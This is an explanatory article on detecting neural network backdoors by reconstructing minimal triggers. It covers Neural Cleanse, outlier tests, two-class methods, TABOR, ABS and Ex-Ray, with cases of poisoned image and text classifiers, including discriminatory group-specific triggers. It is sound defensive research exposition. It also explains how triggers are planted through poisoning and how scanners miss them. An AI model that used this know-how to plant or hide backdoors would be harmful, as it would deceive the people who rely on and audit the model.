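# Detecting neural network backdoors by reconstructing minimal triggers, including triggers that work on only one demographic group

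## What a backdoor is and what a model scanner has to work with

A backdoor, often called a Trojan, is a behaviour that somebody has trained into a neural network and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects. A person who receives a model from elsewhere does not know the trigger and cannot simply test it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recover the trigger from the model alone. One of the main techniques, trigger inversion, reconstructs a possible trigger by optimisation. For each class, the scanner (the person examining the model) searches for the smallest pattern that sends nearly all test inputs to that class, and treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of tampering. This works well on some backdoors and poorly on others. The harder cases include triggers that work only on inputs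 from one demographic group, such as one sex or one religion.

### Classifiers, triggers and target classes

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes; the class with the highest probability is the label. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which a training algorithm adjusts to make the labels match the correct ones in a training set as closely as possible. Anyone who can alter the training set can therefore alter the model, and doing so deliberately is called training data poisoning. In a typical backdoor attack, the poisoned examples contain the trigger and are labeled with a class the attacker chooses, called the target class, so that training makes the model predict that class when the trigger is present.

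*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard image example, a backdoored model that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of the sign. The backdoored model averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images (those without the trigger), compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor. With the yellow square in place, the backdoored model labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

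*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) describes a backdoor in a text model that labels film reviews positive or negative. The trigger was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", which could appear anywhere in the review, and the target class was "positive". When 2% of the training reviews were poisoned (200 out of 10,000), the model labeled 96.76% of the test reviews containing the trigger "positive". Its accuracy on clean reviews was 84.18%, compared with 84.50% for a clean model.

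The 90.3% and the 96.76% are attack success rates, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. *BFClass* (2021), a defence for text classifiers, reports that successful attacks usually have a rate above 90%. The rate includes mistakes that the model would have made without the trigger. Dai and Chen's clean model misclassified about 15% of reviews that had no trigger, so if those errors fell evenly on positive and negative reviews, a success rate of 15% would not be evidence that the trigger had any effect.

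*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), which introduced trigger inversion, defines a backdoor rather strictly. The trigger must send inputs of any true class to the same target class, and the unexpected behaviour must appear if and only if the trigger is present. Real attacks can be narrower. The yellow square, for example, was meant to change the classification of stop signs only. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection that the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020. It describes some triggers that worked only on a single source class, others that worked only at one spot in the image, and others that worked only in one colour, with the same patch having no effect outside those conditions.

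### Why testing on clean data does not reveal a backdoor

A buyer normally measures a model's accuracy on held-back labelled data and accepts the model if the figure reaches an agreed threshold. An attacker knows this and aims for a model that passes. The check fails because the clean data doesn't contain the trigger. In another of Gu and colleagues' experiments, on handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. A buyer who tests more clean images only measures more precisely the behaviour that the attacker left alone. Across 90 versions of that attack, the error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest model's, and in some versions it was slightly lower.

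A backdoor sometimes has a subtler effect on a model's clean results. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the traffic-sign trigger, average clean accuracy fell by only about three points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer would have noticed that drop by comparing the model with a version trained without the backdoor, but buyers don't have one, and a model can be weak on one class for many innocent reasons. Wang and colleagues tried a related check, testing whether a model's errors on clean inputs favour the target class, and found that it consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, a traffic-sign classifier.

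Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. On clean Swedish signs, the retrained model was slightly more accurate than one that started from a clean classifier (74.9% against 72.7%). When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other model still reached 70.2%. A developer can therefore pass on someone else's backdoor without knowing it.

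### Adversarial examples, mislabelling and bias

A scanner has to distinguish backdoors from several other failures that look like them. One is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues note that such an alteration works only on the image it was made for, while one backdoor trigger works on many inputs. They also note that an adversarial example, unlike a backdoor, requires no tampering with the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an adversary must solve an optimisation problem to make an adversarial example, whereas someone using a backdoor only has to add the trigger pattern.

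Backdoors are hard to distinguish from weaknesses that nobody planted. A "universal" adversarial perturbation is a single alteration that fools an untampered model on many inputs, and Li and colleagues call these perturbations a kind of natural backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe similar "natural Trojans". For example, a model that has learnt to associate cows with grassy backgrounds has a shortcut that an attacker could exploit, though nobody planted it. False alarms were a major difficulty throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had picked up plain misclassification. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the American standards institute NIST (2025) cites a theoretical result by Khaddaj and colleagues that nobody can tell backdoors from naturally occurring features of the data without some further assumption about the attack. A search for minimal triggers assumes that the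 planted pattern is much smaller than any natural pattern with the same effect. The search can establish that an unusually small pattern can push inputs into some class, but other evidence is needed to determine whether somebody planted it on purpose.

Wang and colleagues count mislabelling without a trigger as poisoning but not as a backdoor. For example, an attacker might train a face classifier to identify photographs of Barack Obama as Bill Gates. Anyone who tests the model on photographs of Obama will see the error.

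Ordinary bias, too, is visible on clean inputs. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) defines bias as systematic discrimination by a model on the basis of attributes such as race or gender, and measures it as the absolute difference between the model's accuracy on two groups. An auditor with a clean test set and a record of who belongs to which group can compute this difference directly. Most backdoors have little effect on it. In a text classifier with a conventional backdoor, Xue and colleagues found that accuracy on the two groups differed by less than 0.2%. But a model with a discriminatory backdoor can also pass the fairness audit on clean data, because it can treat the groups unequally only when the trigger appears.

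### What the scanner has, and what is missing

Wang and colleagues assume that the scanner has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean inputs, and enough computing power to run and modify the model. With access to the model's parameters, the scanner can compute gradients, which show how much the probability of a chosen class would rise or fall if each pixel of an input changed slightly. Trigger inversion depends on these gradients. The scanner starts from an arbitrary pattern, computes which small changes to the pattern would push the clean inputs towards the suspected class, makes those changes, and repeats.

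The clean set can be very small. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, Li and colleagues gave the defender 100 images, ten per class, compared with 5,000 per class in the full training set. They say a set like this is enough for accurate detection but far too small to train a replacement model from scratch. The scanner needs labels so it can choose images from outside the class it is testing. Adding a pattern to an image of a stop sign can't show whether the pattern makes the model classify other images as stop signs.

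The scanner has neither the trigger nor the poisoned training data. Li and colleagues explain that the data may be unavailable because a company or government bought the model without rights to the data, or because the model is so old that the data are lost. Reese and colleagues add models from open-source repositories, and explain that TrojAI concentrated on scanning after training because so many organisations are in this position.

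It is much less clear how often such organisations encounter a backdoor. NIST says poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. It documents real cases involving Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, but none of them, as NIST describes them, involves a trigger. Nearly everything known about detection therefore comes from models that researchers backdoored themselves. TrojAI alone produced 19,264 models for its tests, about half of which contained Trojans.

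The task changes if any of these conditions changes. A scanner that can only send inputs to a remote service and see the answers has no gradients, so it must estimate the effect of each change by trial, which takes far more queries. Text causes a milder version of this problem even with full access to the model. Reese and colleagues note that gradients reach the pixels of an image but not the words of a text, because a language model first converts the words into discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly. To get around this, Li and colleagues discuss searching for the pattern in an internal layer of the network, where the values are continuous. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

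A clean set is often the easiest missing resource to obtain, since a hundred labelled photographs are not hard to collect. If even that is impossible, the scanner has to rely on examining the parameters. A scanner who already knew the trigger would not need to search for it, and could add it to the test inputs and count how many the model then classifies differently.

Trigger inversion is one of several defences, which differ mainly in what the defender must have. A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples. NIST describes methods that look for outliers or separate clusters in the model's internal representations of the training examples; these work better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) applies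 the same general strategy to text, and needs neither trusted data nor knowledge of the trigger. A defender who must deploy a suspect model can filter its inputs at run time. Reese and colleagues describe one such filter, STRIP, which superimposes other inputs on each incoming one and measures the uncertainty of the predictions. A trigger should override everything else in the picture, so the label should hardly change. STRIP needs only the model's outputs, but it can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running any inputs. It is fast, but according to Reese and colleagues it works best on small models with reference sets for comparison, and degrades badly on large ones. Inversion takes much more computation, yet they judge it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds,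 especially as the models grew. It also gives the scanner a candidate trigger to inspect and test. However, it usually assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern, a weakness NIST also finds in model inspection.

A trigger can also be group-specific, meaning that it changes the model's output on inputs from one demographic group, the target group, and mostly leaves the outputs for other groups unchanged. A demographic group consists of people who share one value of a protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic such as sex, age, race or religion. Women and Muslims are two examples. In text, the attribute may belong to the subject of a comment rather than to its author. In Xue and colleagues' example, the model labels a toxic comment on a Jewish topic as harmless if it contains the trigger, but still labels toxic comments about other groups correctly when they contain the same trigger.

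## Searching for the smallest trigger for each class

Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues, 2019) runs one search per class and then compares the sizes of the patterns it recovers. Later scanners search differently or measure something else, but they still compute one number per class and look for a class that stands out, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CSO-LLM*, a paper on scanning language models.

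### Stamping a pattern onto an image

The search needs a way to express any possible trigger as numbers that it can adjust. Wang and colleagues use two arrays. The pattern, δ, holds a colour for every pixel. The mask, m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the image at that point. If x is the original image, the stamped image x′ is, pixel by pixel:

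x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

Where the mask is 1, the pattern's colour replaces the original colour, and where the mask is 0, the image stays as it was. Values in between blend the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 200, the pattern has brightness 0 (black) there and the mask is 0.25, the stamped pixel has brightness 150.

The mask uses fractions, even though a real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't, because the search follows gradients, which requires coverage that can change by small amounts. The code released with the paper (Wang, 2018, *visualizer.py*) keeps the mask between 0 and 1 by passing unrestricted numbers through a smooth S-shaped function.

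The size of a trigger is the sum of its mask values, written |m|. An opaque 4×4 square has size 16, whatever its colour. A tint with a mask of 0.05 over a whole 32×32 image has size of about 51, roughly three times that of the square, although a person would probably notice the square first. The measure therefore suits patches much better than triggers that change every pixel slightly.

### Making the pattern as small as possible

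For a candidate class t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise this quantity over the clean images:

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output on the stamped image, and ℓ is the classification loss, which measures how far that output is from a confident prediction of class t. Wang and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to t. It is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain of t, and about 4.6 when the model gives t a probability of 1%. λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each unit of trigger size.

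If λ is too low, the search finds a pattern that works but does little to shrink it, and if λ is too high, the best solution to the objective is an empty mask that changes no labels. No single value works for every class and model, so Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep the share of clean images that flip to class t above 99%.

In the code, the search begins with λ at 0, so the pattern can cover as much of the image as necessary. Once at least 99% of images have flipped for ten rounds in a row, the code sets λ to a small positive value and the mask starts to shrink. After each further run of ten successful rounds, it multiplies λ by a fixed factor, 1.5 by default. After ten rounds in a row below 99%, it divides λ by a somewhat larger factor, which lets the mask grow back. The code keeps the smallest mask from any round that reached 99%. It stops early once λ has both risen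 and fallen and the best mask has barely shrunk for 20 rounds.

If no round reaches a 99% success rate, the code still returns the last mask, which may be small only because it doesn't work. Anyone comparing mask sizes should first check the success rate for each class.

The scanner repeats the search for every class because the attacker's target class is unknown and because a mask's size has to be compared with others to tell whether it is unusually small. A mask of size 60 might be tiny for one model and ordinary for another, depending on the image resolution and how different the classes look. The scanner compares masks across classes of the same model, so it does not need a clean model for reference.

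### Why a backdoor makes one class easy to reach

The method relies on a backdoor creating a shortcut to its target class. A clean traffic-sign model separates stop signs from other signs by their shape, colour and lettering. A pattern that makes it label all other signs as stop signs has to override these features on signs that differ from one another, which normally takes a large change. If the model has been trained on a trigger for that class, adding the trigger to any image can produce the same label, regardless of what else the image contains.

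Suppose that the trigger has size 16 and works on any image. The smallest pattern that works on any image then cannot be larger than 16, because the trigger is itself such a pattern. If d(t) is the size of the smallest pattern for the target class t, and |T| is the size of the trigger, then:

d(t) ≤ |T|

This follows from the definitions alone. Detecting the backdoor also requires |T| to be far below d(i) for every other class i, which is an assumption about attackers and images. Wang and colleagues justify it by noting that an attacker wants a small trigger to avoid notice, but an attacker who accepts a large one can escape the test.

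The bound also applies only to a trigger that meets the same 99% requirement as the search, and three of the triggers in Wang and colleagues' experiments worked on only 97.0% to 97.4% of images. They report that detection was not sensitive to the exact requirement, so this gap probably matters little. A more serious problem is that d(t) is the true minimum, while the scanner can use only what the search found. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a study of data poisoning, warns that Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a local minimum, a pattern that no small adjustment improves even though a much smaller one exists. It can then miss even the patch triggers it was designed to find.

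Besides the trigger's size, how quickly the search succeeds can also indicate a shortcut. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a scanner for models that match images with text, runs the search through the data only once and flags a class if the average loss is unusually low and the recovered trigger unusually effective. For four backdoored models trained on a standard set of object photographs, the recovered triggers for the target class succeeded on 73% to 99% of images, at least 50 percentage points more than for any other class. In the clean model, the rate for the corresponding class was under 8%.

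### Picking out the unusual class

After the searches, the scanner has one size per class and has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Suppose a model has ten classes and the searches produce these invented sizes:

12, 78, 82, 85, 88, 90, 93, 95, 99, 104

The median is 89, halfway between the two middle values. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 77, 11, 7, 4, 1, 1, 4, 6, 10 and 15. The median of those distances is 6.5. This figure is called the median absolute deviation, or MAD, and measures how much the sizes normally vary. Wang and colleagues multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this scaled figure:

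77 ÷ (1.4826 × 6.5) ≈ 8.0

Wang and colleagues treat a class as backdoored if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. The class with a trigger of size 12 has an index well above 2. The class with the largest trigger, of size 104, has an index of only 1.6. Even a higher index would not mark it as backdoored, since a large trigger means that the class is hard to reach.

Medians are useful here because a backdoored class hardly affects them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same class would be only about 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, because its unusually small trigger inflates the standard deviation. But medians resist this distortion only while most classes are clean, which Wang and colleagues assume.

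In this example, the test would flag any pattern smaller than about 70, so the trigger doesn't have to be tiny. But this cut-off depends on how much the sizes vary across the other classes. A mask's size can't be below zero, so if the MAD is more than about a third of the median, even an empty pattern can't reach an index of 2. Anyone who gets a clean result should check the spread of the sizes before relying on it.

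An index above 2 is weaker evidence of a backdoor when a model has many classes. Wang and colleagues interpret it as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier, but on a normal curve about 2.3% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. On average, that is about 0.23 classes out of 10, or 29 out of 1,283. For models with many classes, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) suggests a p-value based on order statistics, which accounts for the number of classes by estimating how likely the most extreme one would be to look this extreme if none had a backdoor.

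### Models with two classes

The outlier test cannot work on a model with two classes. If the searches find patterns of sizes 12 and 90, the median is 51 and each size is 39 away from it, so the MAD is also 39. The index of the smaller pattern is 39 ÷ (1.4826 × 39), or about 0.67. The distance from the median always cancels, so any two unequal sizes, even 89 and 90, give the same index, which is below the threshold of 2.

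With a third class, the index can vary, but it is unreliable. For example, the sizes 78, 88 and 90 were all unremarkable in the earlier list. On their own, they have a median of 88 and a MAD of 2, so the class with size 78 gets an index of 3.4 and the test flags it. The same pattern had an index of only 1.1 among the ten sizes.

Two-class models are common. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) gives the examples of disease diagnosis and sorting reviews into positive and negative. Another example is a filter that labels comments toxic or harmless, in which a trigger might work only on comments about one religion.

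Xiang and colleagues found that a scanner can instead flag any pattern below a fixed size, but only with a different cut-off for each kind of data. The masks recovered from models for 96×96 images were generally larger than those from models for 32×32 images, for both backdoored and clean classes. Choosing the cut-off would require models for the same task that were known to be clean, and anyone who had those could use one in place of the suspect model.

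Xiang and colleagues therefore measure whether a pattern made for one image also works on others. The scanner takes a clean image of one class and finds the smallest change that makes the model give it the other label. It then applies this change to the remaining images of the same class and records the share that also flip. One search may miss the pattern that transfers best, so the scanner repeats it from random starting points until no new images flip for several rounds. Averaging the resulting share over all the images gives the expected transferability.

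The smallest change that makes a clean model assign one image to a given class exploits something particular to that image, so it seldom works on others. If the model has a backdoor, the change is often the trigger or something close to it, and it works on most other images.

The threshold is one half for every dataset, and a short argument explains why. Pick two images of the class at random. Let M be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − M − N, the change works in one direction only, and by symmetry either direction is equally likely. The chance that the first image's change works on the second is therefore:

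M + ½(1 − M − N) = ½ + ½(M − N)

This is above one half exactly when mutual success is more common than mutual failure. Xiang and colleagues' claim that mutual failure is more common in clean models is empirical. They tested it on 50 pairs of images for each of six clean models. For most pairs, a single change that flipped both images had to be larger than the change either image needed alone.

The tests used two-class tasks made from six image datasets, with 20 clean images per class. The version of the method that searches for faint changes added to the whole image identified 136 of 145 models with backdoors of that kind and flagged none of the 145 clean models. The version that uses Neural Cleanse's search for patches identified 103 of 105 models with patch backdoors but wrongly flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones. Someone who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would run both versions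 and wrongly flag about one clean model in ten.

For text, comparing two classes can identify the wrong one as the target. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes scanners that judge a text model by the loss and attack success rate of the trigger they recover. However, some ordinary words also flip labels very well. Li, Yang and colleagues studied a film-review classifier with a backdoor that made it answer "positive" whenever a review included the phrase "Tell me seriously." They added each of about 30,000 words and word fragments to the reviews and measured how far the model moved towards the wrong answer. The strongest word for "negative" ("bland") had more effect than the strongest for "positive" ("Effective"), so a scanner that compared the two would have chosen the wrong target class. "Seriously", from the actual trigger phrase, ranked only 830th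 for "positive". The clean version of the model showed an even larger difference between its classes, so a scanner could not use the size of the difference either.

Li, Yang and colleagues then penalised words that shifted the model's internal representation of a negative review towards those of ordinary positive reviews. This raised "seriously" to second place.

### The first results and the cost

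Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored image models and their clean counterparts. They trained four of the backdoored models themselves, one each for handwritten digits, German traffic signs and two collections of faces. The trigger for these four was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face models from the earlier Trojan Attack, whose inventors designed the triggers to excite particular neurons (units inside the network). One trigger was a square and the other a watermark, and each covered 7% of the image.

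Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean model had one below 2. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they ran the searches on half of the test images instead of the training images. This was an encouraging first result, but it came from only eleven networks, since the two Trojan Attack models shared a clean counterpart. All the triggers were also fixed patterns in a fixed place.

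The test was less precise about which class was the target. In the model called YouTube Face, which recognises 1,283 people, it correctly flagged the target class but also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. It flagged one such class in the Trojan Attack model with the square. Chance can't be the whole explanation for the 23, even though a normal curve would produce 29, because the test flagged no class in the clean version of the same model. Wang and colleagues consider these false alarms harmless, since the classes are easier to reach than the others and retraining the model to fix them lowers its accuracy by less than 1%. But someone trying to work out whom the attacker wanted to impersonate would be left with 24 candidates.

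Search time grows with the number of classes. For YouTube Face, the search averaged 14.6 seconds per class on one Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. For the larger Trojan Attack models, with 2,622 classes, Wang and colleagues estimated that the full search would take up to 17 days. Newer hardware is faster, but Reese and colleagues say the search often needs careful tuning to find a meaningful pattern.

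Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by stopping most searches early. A search finds a rough version of its pattern within the first few rounds and refines it in the remaining ones. They therefore ran all the searches briefly, ranked the classes by pattern size after each round, and stopped when the list of the 100 classes with the smallest patterns was fairly stable. They completed the searches only for those 100 classes and another 100 chosen at random. The random classes are essential because the scanner must estimate the normal spread of pattern sizes from ordinary classes, and the 100 with the smallest patterns are not ordinary.

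On YouTube Face, this shortcut took 1.3 hours, 75% less than the full search. The anomaly index hardly changed (3.92 versus 3.91), and false alarms fell from 23 to 9. The shortcut can miss a backdoor if the target class is slow to reach the top of the ranking, but in this model the target's rank settled after about 12 rounds.

### Checking a flagged class

The simplest way to test the pattern recovered for a flagged class is to stamp it on clean images that were set aside before the search. If it flips few of them to that class, the pattern is specific to the images used in the search. In Wang and colleagues' six models, every recovered pattern succeeded on more than 97.5% of images, slightly more than the attackers' own triggers did.

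A high success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor because the search requires a high success rate for every class, including the clean ones. *Pick your Poison* shows Neural Cleanse recovering patterns with near-perfect success for classes that nobody had tampered with, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A pattern with a high success rate suggests a backdoor only if it is also unusually small.

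The scanner should also look at the pattern. In one case in *Pick your Poison*, the pattern recovered for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. Such a pattern works without a backdoor because it is an example of the class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes how a class with strong or unusual features of its own can look like a target class in a clean model and compete with the real target in a backdoored one. A compact patch in one corner that resembles nothing in the class is more suspicious. In the four models with a white square, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the square, with a few pixels missing or in other colours.

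But a real backdoor can also produce a pattern that looks nothing like the trigger. In both Trojan Attack models, the recovered pattern was far smaller than the trigger, had a different shape, and was in a different part of the image. The table gives the sizes that Wang and colleagues report, along with the results of a retraining test.

| Backdoored model | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the recovered pattern | Attack success after retraining with the recovered pattern | Attack success after retraining on clean images only |
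|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig (65 faces) | 576 | 171.1 | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Part of the difference in size arises because the search penalises every unit of mask, so it drops any pixel that the model doesn't need. Attackers have no such reason to keep the trigger small, and a 24×24 white square contains many pixels that add nothing once the model has recognised the rest. Wang and colleagues add that the model may not have learnt the exact shape and colour of the trigger, in which case a slightly different pattern can work better than the original.

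For the Trojan Attack models, they suggest that training for particular neurons affected others too, so that many different patterns could set off the backdoor, and the search returned the smallest. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found that other backdoored classifiers also respond to several triggers. Without access to the original trigger or the training data, they produced alternative triggers for the same model by having a person pick out colours and patches from adversarial images. The recovered pattern is therefore good evidence that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't reliably show what the attacker's trigger looks like. A guard who searched incoming photographs for the recovered pattern could miss the real trigger.

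Comparing internal activations partly avoids this problem, since two patterns that look different may still work through the same neurons. Wang and colleagues picked out the 1% of neurons in each network's second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to triggered images compared with clean ones. Those neurons alone were enough for the backdoor to work. In the traffic-sign model, their average activation was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered pattern and 304 with the real trigger. The match was looser in the Trojan Attack model with the square, where the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1. When they chose the top 1% separately for the recovered pattern and the real trigger, the two sets shared between 58% and 89% of their neurons in the four white-square models, but only 10% and 12% in the Trojan Attack models.

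A scanner doesn't have the real trigger, so it can only do part of this. It can compare the activations caused by the recovered pattern with those from clean images. It is sensible to do the same with the patterns for a few unflagged classes, since any pattern that changes the label must change some activations. If the model is already in use and somebody has saved inputs that it got suspiciously wrong, the scanner can check whether those inputs activate the same neurons as the recovered pattern. Wang and colleagues built a filter on this principle. With its threshold set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the white-square models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models.

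The retraining test is the most informative and most demanding test in the table. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training data, stamped the recovered pattern on a fifth of those images without changing their correct labels, and trained the model for a single pass. For PubFig, which is small, they used all the training data. If the recovered pattern works through the backdoor, the model should learn to ignore the real trigger too. In all six models, the real trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less, and the largest loss of ordinary accuracy was 3.6 percentage points.

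The last column of the table shows the control, which was retraining on clean images alone. This left the four white-square backdoors almost intact, so the recovered pattern must have made the difference for those models. But it nearly or completely removed the Trojan Attack backdoors, so for those two models, successful retraining with the pattern is weak evidence that the pattern was right. The test should therefore be run both with and without the pattern. It also needs far more data than the search does. A tenth of the traffic-sign training set is about 3,500 images, and a scanner may have only a hundred.

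The scanner also can't measure the real trigger's success rate, which the table reports, and has to rely on the recovered pattern instead, which can be misleading. Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the Trojan Attack model with the square by switching off the 30% of neurons most closely associated with the recovered pattern. The pattern's success rate dropped to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. After any repair, the scanner should search every class again, because a model that no longer responds to the recovered pattern may still respond to the attacker's trigger or to a different one.

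## Choosing a search for other kinds of trigger

Neural Cleanse assumes that one fixed pattern works on every image, that the pattern covers few pixels, and that small size is enough to distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one. Later methods drop one or more of these assumptions. However, a search that allows more kinds of pattern more easily finds one that works on a clean model, so each method needs another way to exclude natural patterns.

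### Judging a patch by more than its size

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) still search for patches but do not rely on size alone. They ran a mask-and-pattern search on one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier. Many of the patterns unrelated to the planted trigger were very large or scattered across the image. Some were compact but worked by covering the sign. Sometimes the search found the planted trigger but added unnecessary pixels around it.

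TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults. One penalty grows with the size of the mask, much as in Neural Cleanse. Another measures scatter by comparing each mask value with its neighbours:

s(m) = Σ (m[i, j] − m[i, j+1])² + Σ (m[i, j] − m[i+1, j])²

For example, an opaque 4×4 square in the corner of an image and 16 isolated pixels away from the edges both have size 16. The square has a scatter of 8 and the isolated pixels have a scatter of 64.

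To exclude patterns that hide the object, TABOR blanks out the pixels under the mask and penalises the pattern if the model no longer predicts the image's true class. To remove unnecessary pixels, it runs the model on the pattern alone and penalises the pattern if the model does not predict the target class.

After the search, TABOR gives each class's pattern a score:

log(size) + log(scatter) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

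Size and scatter are fractions of their largest possible values. a₁ is the share of clean images that the pattern flips, a₂ is the model's accuracy when the pixels under the mask are blank, and a₃ is its accuracy when it sees only the most important features of the stamped images. A low score is suspicious. If the corner square and the isolated pixels did equally well on the last three terms, the square's score would be lower by log 8, or about 2.1. TABOR then applies the same median-based outlier test as Neural Cleanse, so it too fails on models with two classes.

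The scanner needs a set of clean test images. Guo and colleagues assume that the user can see only the model's output probabilities, but their search uses gradient descent, which normally requires the parameters.

TABOR is limited to geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of images. Guo and colleagues argue that a trigger in the middle would probably cover something important, and they exclude irregular triggers such as watermarks. TABOR is therefore a more selective search for patches and does not help with other kinds of trigger.

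### Stimulating single neurons

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation, 2019) starts from the model's neurons instead of the image. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a later search method, describes ABS as based on the finding that certain neurons in a backdoored model represent the trigger, and that setting their activations within a narrow range greatly raises the probability of the target class.

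ABS changes the activation of one neuron at a time on clean images and records how the class probabilities change. A neuron that pushes many different images towards the same class becomes a candidate. ABS then searches for an input pattern that strongly activates this neuron, and flags the model if a pattern within a size limit makes it classify enough clean images as that class.

The candidate neurons suggest which class the backdoor targets and give the search a starting point. However, ABS still reconstructs a pattern of limited size, so it has trouble with large triggers that vary between images. It could also miss a backdoor that needs several neurons at once, since changing any one of them might have little effect.

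### Comparing the trigger with natural class differences

*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, drops the requirement that a trigger be small. In one of its examples, a model labels a cat as a bird if a butterfly is also in the picture. The butterfly can be large, and various butterflies work, so neither a size limit nor a fixed pattern describes the trigger. A butterfly's features differ from a bird's, but in a clean model, a pattern that changes the label from cat to bird normally has to add bird features or suppress cat features. The paper's method, Ex-Ray, tests whether a recovered pattern does either.

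Ex-Ray needs another scanner, such as ABS, to recover a pattern first. It then searches the features at one of the model's internal layers for the smallest set that distinguishes cats from birds. A set qualifies if swapping those features between a cat image and a bird image also swaps the two labels. Ex-Ray repeats this with clean cat images and the same images with the recovered pattern added.

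This produces two masks over the internal features. M₁ marks the features that separate the two classes naturally, and M₂ marks the features that the pattern changes. The values can be fractions, which makes a gradient search possible. Ex-Ray treats the pattern as natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

β is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose that M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If M₂ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5), the overlap is 1.5, which is all of the smaller mask, so the pattern is natural. If M₂ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), the overlap is zero.

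With few images, two masks can differ even when they describe the same natural difference. Ex-Ray therefore also tests each mask on the other mask's pair of image sets. The pattern counts as natural if swapping the features in M₁ changes the labels between plain and stamped cats, and swapping those in M₂ changes them between cats and birds. Each swap has to work on more than 80% of images. Ex-Ray flags the model if any recovered pattern fails these tests.

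The swap must work in both directions. Copying bird features into cat images would find the strong features of birds, but a pattern can also work in a clean model by suppressing cat features. Such a pattern would have little in common with the bird features, so a scanner that swapped in only one direction would raise a false alarm.

The advantage of comparing internal features is clearest in a face classifier that Liu and colleagues tested. When Barbara Bush appeared in a photograph of George H. W. Bush, the backdoored model labelled it George W. Bush. The patterns recovered from this model and from a clean one both looked like noise. But in the clean model the pattern changed only features that normally distinguish father from son, while in the backdoored model it changed quite different ones.

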